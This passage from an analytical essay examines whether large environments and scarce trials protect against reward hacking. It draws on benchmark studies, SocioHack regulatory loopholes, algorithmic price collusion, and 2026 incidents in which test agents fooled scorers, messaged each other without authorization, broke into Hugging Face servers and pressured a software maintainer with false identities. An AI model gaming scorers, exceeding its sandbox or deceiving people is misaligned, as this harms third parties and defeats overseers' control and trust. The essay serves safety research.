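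Their explanation is geometric. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies of its actions in each state. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. But once training reaches a face, it can continue only along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen each time training reaches another face and has to turn again.

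In separate experiments, Karwowski and colleagues changed one property of the environment at a time. The number of states had no significant effect on how far the true reward fell. The true reward fell slightly less in environments with more actions and slightly more for agents that gave more weight to distant rewards, but both correlations were weak, with magnitudes of about 0.06 and 0.07.

This result suggests that a larger environment does not by itself make a flawed proxy safer, which is relevant to premise 4. It provides almost no evidence about premise 3, because the agents did not have to search. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which is given a complete model of the environment from the start. In their random environments, any state could lead directly to any other, so no exploit was far away. The Tower of Hanoi puzzles in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied the model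 and the number of disks, but the planted hacks were available at every size.

A proper test would cross several sizes of environment with several search budgets, and repeat the whole set for weaker and stronger agents. The delivery example could serve as the environment. Suppose that in a simulated city a driver can mark parcels as delivered early at exactly one address. Experimenters could then enlarge the city without adding exploits. If each trial tests one address at random, these are the chances of finding the trick:

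| Addresses | 1,000 trials | 100,000 trials | 10 million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

This blind searcher needs a hundred times as many trials in a city a hundred times larger. For a real agent, the experimenters would measure how many trials it takes for half the runs to end in reward hacking, and how quickly that number grows with the city. If it grows in proportion to the number of addresses, size gives the protection that premise 3 claims. If it hardly grows, the agent is generalizing or following clues, and the number of addresses is not a useful measure of protection.

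Comparing agents in cities of different sizes would show how extra capability helps. A stronger agent might need a hundredth of the trials in every city, in which case a city a hundred times larger would cancel its advantage. Or the number of trials it needs might grow more slowly with city size than the weaker agent's, so its advantage would be greater in larger cities. The reply is much stronger if capable agents follow the second pattern, but tests in a single environment can't distinguish the two.

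The experimenters would also have to make honest deliveries equally difficult in every city, since Thaman's harder tasks produced more exploits even though the shortcuts stayed the same. They should keep the intermediate rewards the same too, and report results for pretrained models separately from those for networks trained from scratch. A second version of the experiment could make the trick work at a fixed share of addresses, which would show whether city size matters when exploit density stays the same. The experimenters should record when each agent first tries the trick and when it begins to use it regularly, because a large city might delay either one.

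Each combination of city, budget and agent would need many runs, because even if 100 runs produce no reward hacking, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Running the most capable language models at the largest budgets would also cost too much. Thaman paid $5 to $50 for each attempt at a task, and at the lower price a single run of ten million trials would cost $50 million. Researchers would have to test those budgets with small networks in a fast simulator.

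## Whether prior knowledge can replace trial and error

In the simulated city, a network trained from scratch would have to find the parcel trick by chance, but a language model might look for it from the start. Premise 1 (an optimizer finds exploits only by trying them or something close) and premise 5 (it starts with no information about where they are) therefore look weaker for *language-model agents*, language models that carry out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

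Such an agent may recall an exploit from its training text, which contradicts premise 5. It may also work one out during the task by reading code or documentation, which contradicts premise 1. But earlier reinforcement learning may have rewarded similar behaviour on other tasks, in which case the agent did learn by trial and error, though not in the environment where the exploit appears. It is often hard to tell which of these happened.

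### Agents that can read the scorer

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published early figures in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7 percent of 1,087 runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, it did so in about 30 percent of 128 runs, and on one problem it did so every time. METR's main explanation for the difference was that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench but usually not on HCAST.

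An agent that can read the scorer doesn't need trials to learn what the scorer accepts. If a program measures speed with a clock that the agent can change, reading the code reveals an exploit that the agent might never find in thousands of honest attempts to write faster software. But the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would give agents the same tasks with the scorer visible in half the runs. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* has prompted a replication attempt, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, which concentrates on the most hackable problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model.

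A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

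| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at those. The model could evidently find exploits in these tasks even though doing them honestly would take a person many hours. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

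*EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark, also recorded explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a hidden string in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

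More capable models did not clearly cheat more often in these tests. They presumably know about more exploits, so knowledge alone can't determine how often a model uses one. AISI suspects that the details of training matter a great deal.

### Loopholes in written rules

An agent can read or attack the scorer of a software test. Regulations are different because people wrote them for other people, and finding a gap in them takes some understanding of how institutions work. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated settings, to study whether a language model would find such gaps if it was only trying to score well.

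Thirty-two of the settings come from real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed through amendments. The researchers removed those amendments and checked whether the model would find the same loopholes. Another 20 settings contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

In each round, the model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of loopholes already closed, then writes several plans in prose. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences under fixed rules and calculates a score. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, so the model has to find another. The instructions never mention loopholes. The score is the proxy reward, and the purpose of the regulation stands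 in for the true reward.

Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that used the same number of plans but never changed the model's parameters. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling plans with no feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of closed loopholes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
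| Combining and altering earlier plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, but the no-feedback result in the first row matters more for premise 1. Without feedback, the model found almost nine-tenths as many real loopholes as it did with training, and in the invented worlds it found more than it did with training. It still needed many samples, so its knowledge did not remove the need for search. But on average, its first successful strategy already matched about a third of the amendments.

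Some of this is probably memory, since the researchers took the real loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, many of which the model may have read. In one setting, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination at the lowest fare. The trained model's plan included buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, a well-known trick among frequent flyers. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that setting.

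In a setting about drug patents, the model found loopholes during training in roughly the order American law had closed them, and then found some that are still the subject of proposed bills. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method could be used to test rules before they take effect. But a model that has read about decades of patent disputes could produce the same sequence from memory.

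Memory is a less likely explanation in the invented worlds, because nobody had written about their regulations. But the planted loopholes followed patterns known from research on regulation, and human annotators had checked that each one was discoverable. The model may therefore have recognized a kind of loophole it already knew, which is an easy inference. This still contradicts premise 1, because the model didn't have to try anything in the invented world first.

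SocioHack also tests whether severe consequences for mistakes discourage exploits. When the researchers made the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found most of the loopholes. These penalties only lowered a score, whereas breaking a robot or getting fired would end the search. In three high-stakes settings, making the model's plans less varied cut the share of loopholes found from 70 to 57 percent, the largest effect of any defence applied during training.

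In SocioHack, the model only wrote plans, and a simulator determined whether they worked. A real airline or patent office might respond in ways the simulator did not include. Another language model judged whether a plan matched an amendment, although it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 examples. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can identify a loophole without trials than that it could profit from one.

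### Two ways to learn high prices

Research on pricing algorithms allows a rough comparison of how many trials an agent needs with and without prior knowledge. The algorithms find a profitable strategy that nobody described to them. This isn't strictly reward hacking, because their owners want profit and get it, at the customers' expense.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates an entry after every result. The algorithms could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so each table covered 225 states and had 3,375 entries. The algorithms learned to keep prices well above the competitive level and to punish each other for price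 cuts, but in a typical setting their behaviour took about 850,000 periods to settle.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 agents in a similar market. The agents read the history of prices and profits, wrote notes for themselves and set the next price. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

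That is a more than 2,800-fold difference. If firms changed prices once a day, the Q-learning algorithms would need over 2,300 years, compared with ten months for the language models. The two studies use different endpoints, since Calvano and colleagues waited until each algorithm's strategy had stopped changing for 100,000 periods. Q-learning is also a slow method that explores at random. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

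The market had far fewer states than most Atari games, so its size can't explain why Q-learning took so long. The algorithm visited each table entry about 250 times on average because it started with no knowledge of prices. GPT-4 had already been trained on text about competition and price wars. Under premise 3, customers in a real market with daily prices would be protected from a Q-learning algorithm that had to learn while setting those prices, but not from one trained in a simulator first. They would have much less protection from a language model.

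### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and capture a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw.

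*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 later joined the attack.

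According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The two reports differ about the agents' aim. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the effort went into learning how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score without doing the intended work, though the attack doesn't seem to have gotten them a passing score.

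The agents are very unlikely to have got from a sealed test to another company's servers by blind search. The route went through several systems and depended on flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. The agents had to guess where useful information might be and then make a series of plans to reach it. If Premise 1 means that agents like these can only find an exploit by accident, it is clearly false.

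But the agents also needed a great deal of trial and error, even though their prior knowledge helped them decide where to look. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange when they had a larger reasoning budget.

Prior knowledge also misled the agents. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues say that this was wrong, so the flags might well have been enough. An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not try a flag and learn from the result. Scarce feedback did limit the search here, which is consistent with premise 3. But instead of giving up, the agents extended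 the search to other systems, which did much more harm to everyone else.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

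This matters because an honest solution ends the search for an exploit, just as a broken robot would. If each step has a probability h of solving the task honestly and p of finding an exploit, the agent ends with the exploit in p/(p+h) of cases. This is about 1 percent if h is 1 in 100 and p is 1 in 10,000. If the task is impossible, h is zero and the search ends only when the agent finds the exploit. With the same p, the chance of finding it is about 10 percent after 1,000 steps and 95 percent after 30,000.

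The probability of finding an exploit at each step is the same in both cases, but finding one is rare in one case and almost certain in the other. The agent also has to be persistent, a trait developers want for other reasons. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

Impossible tasks also occur outside badly designed tests. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get online by attacking one of the few services it could reach, but failed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and says that with so many training tasks, it is hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. An office assistant will also encounter broken links, missing permissions and contradictory instructions, probably more often as its environment grows.

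### 122 runs at AISI

A smaller incident took place at AISI later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
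| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The agent was apparently trying to solve the challenge, which required neither tactic. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

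In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This only partly fits the pattern at OpenAI, because agents in other runs acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Nobody had rewarded these agents for deceiving a software maintainer, and they had not practiced it in that test. They could plan it using prior knowledge of how open-source projects accept code and how people respond to pressure. A model trained only through trials in AISI's simulated network would have had no evidence that maintainers existed.

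### Practised in training or worked out during the task

The agents may nevertheless have had practice elsewhere. OpenAI looked back through the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident and found several examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, but it gained access to the program and copied the answer into its submission. The copy earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely.

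Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site didn't let it set the time. It searched its environment, found that it had more control over the machine than anyone intended, and used this to change the time. OpenAI says it rewarded the model in cases like this too. Cheating and probing of this sort increased during the training runs OpenAI examined. Unauthorized messages between agents did not become much more common, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

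Some of the training was very similar to the later incident. Most of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while agents were already using the same service to exchange messages and reach the internet. A defender of premise 1 can fairly say the optimizer had tried "something close to it".

The agents broke into a company's systems in a way they had not used there before, through flaws that OpenAI's review does not trace to training. Training seems to have taught them the general approach of looking for another route when the intended one was closed, and they worked out the particular route during the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. That may reflect its training, but the percentage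 alone can't show this because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

All this evidence about training comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because that was outside their agreed scope. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and they warn that it made errors they may not have caught.

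SocioHack gives more controlled evidence that practice carries over. A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the planted ones, and the same was true in the invented worlds. The comparison between related DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the same conclusion.

If a general habit of looking for shortcuts carries over like this, premise 1 may be true and still offer little protection. The system can do its trial and error in thousands of small, resettable training tasks, where a failure harms nobody. The number of trials a company can allow in the final deployment is then a poor guide to which shortcuts the system will find there.

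The notes a model writes while it works help only modestly in telling the two cases apart. A written plan suggests that the agent worked the exploit out, but AISI found that models often cheated without any reasoning about it in their notes. The behaviour might have become a habit, or the models might simply not have written their reasoning down. A better test would give the same new exploit to copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and count the trials each needed.

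### How much depends on software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from computers, where conditions favour the agent. As in a game, trials are quick and failures are usually easy to undo. Software also comes with manuals, source code and public discussions of its faults, so much of what an agent needs to know is in its training text or available during the task. People who doubt that reward hacking will spread to physical settings can accept all these results and still argue that a robot has none of these advantages.

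Many of the exploits were also close to the grader, and o3 rarely hacked its reward where it usually couldn't see the scorer. A long list of such exploits may mostly show that developers should keep answers and scoring code away from the agents they test. EleutherAI also failed to elicit reward hacking from smaller Qwen models, which is another reason not to assume that any model with broad knowledge will soon find an exploit.

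OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that customers get. The models knew just as much in both conditions, which suggests that instructions can keep an agent from using knowledge it has. The result is weaker evidence about cases where the agent has already tried everything the instructions allow.

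The two July incidents are harder to dismiss as attacks on a nearby grader. Hugging Face's servers and AISI's software maintainer were outside the tests, and neither OpenAI nor AISI could reset them. The agents' mistakes there had consequences, which should have cut the search short if the size argument is right. They eventually did at AISI, where a security alert on July 28, three days after the activity began, led staff to stop every run within an hour.

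A conspicuous trial ends a search only if someone recognizes what it means and has the authority to act. At OpenAI, this protection was slow to work. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, then resumed the tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

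For robots and vehicles, the value of prior knowledge probably depends on whether anyone has written the relevant facts down. Suppose a language model plans the work of the robot that plugs in cables. It may know from its training text that inspectors often check a connector only by looking at it, so it could propose leaving a plug slightly loose without having tried it. But it won't know how far this particular plug can stick out before an inspector notices, or how hard the gripper must press to leave it in that position. The robot would have to find that out by trial and error, which can go no faster than its arm can move.

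Prior knowledge may therefore help most with exploits that involve the people, records and software around a machine, and least with exploits that depend on friction or wear.
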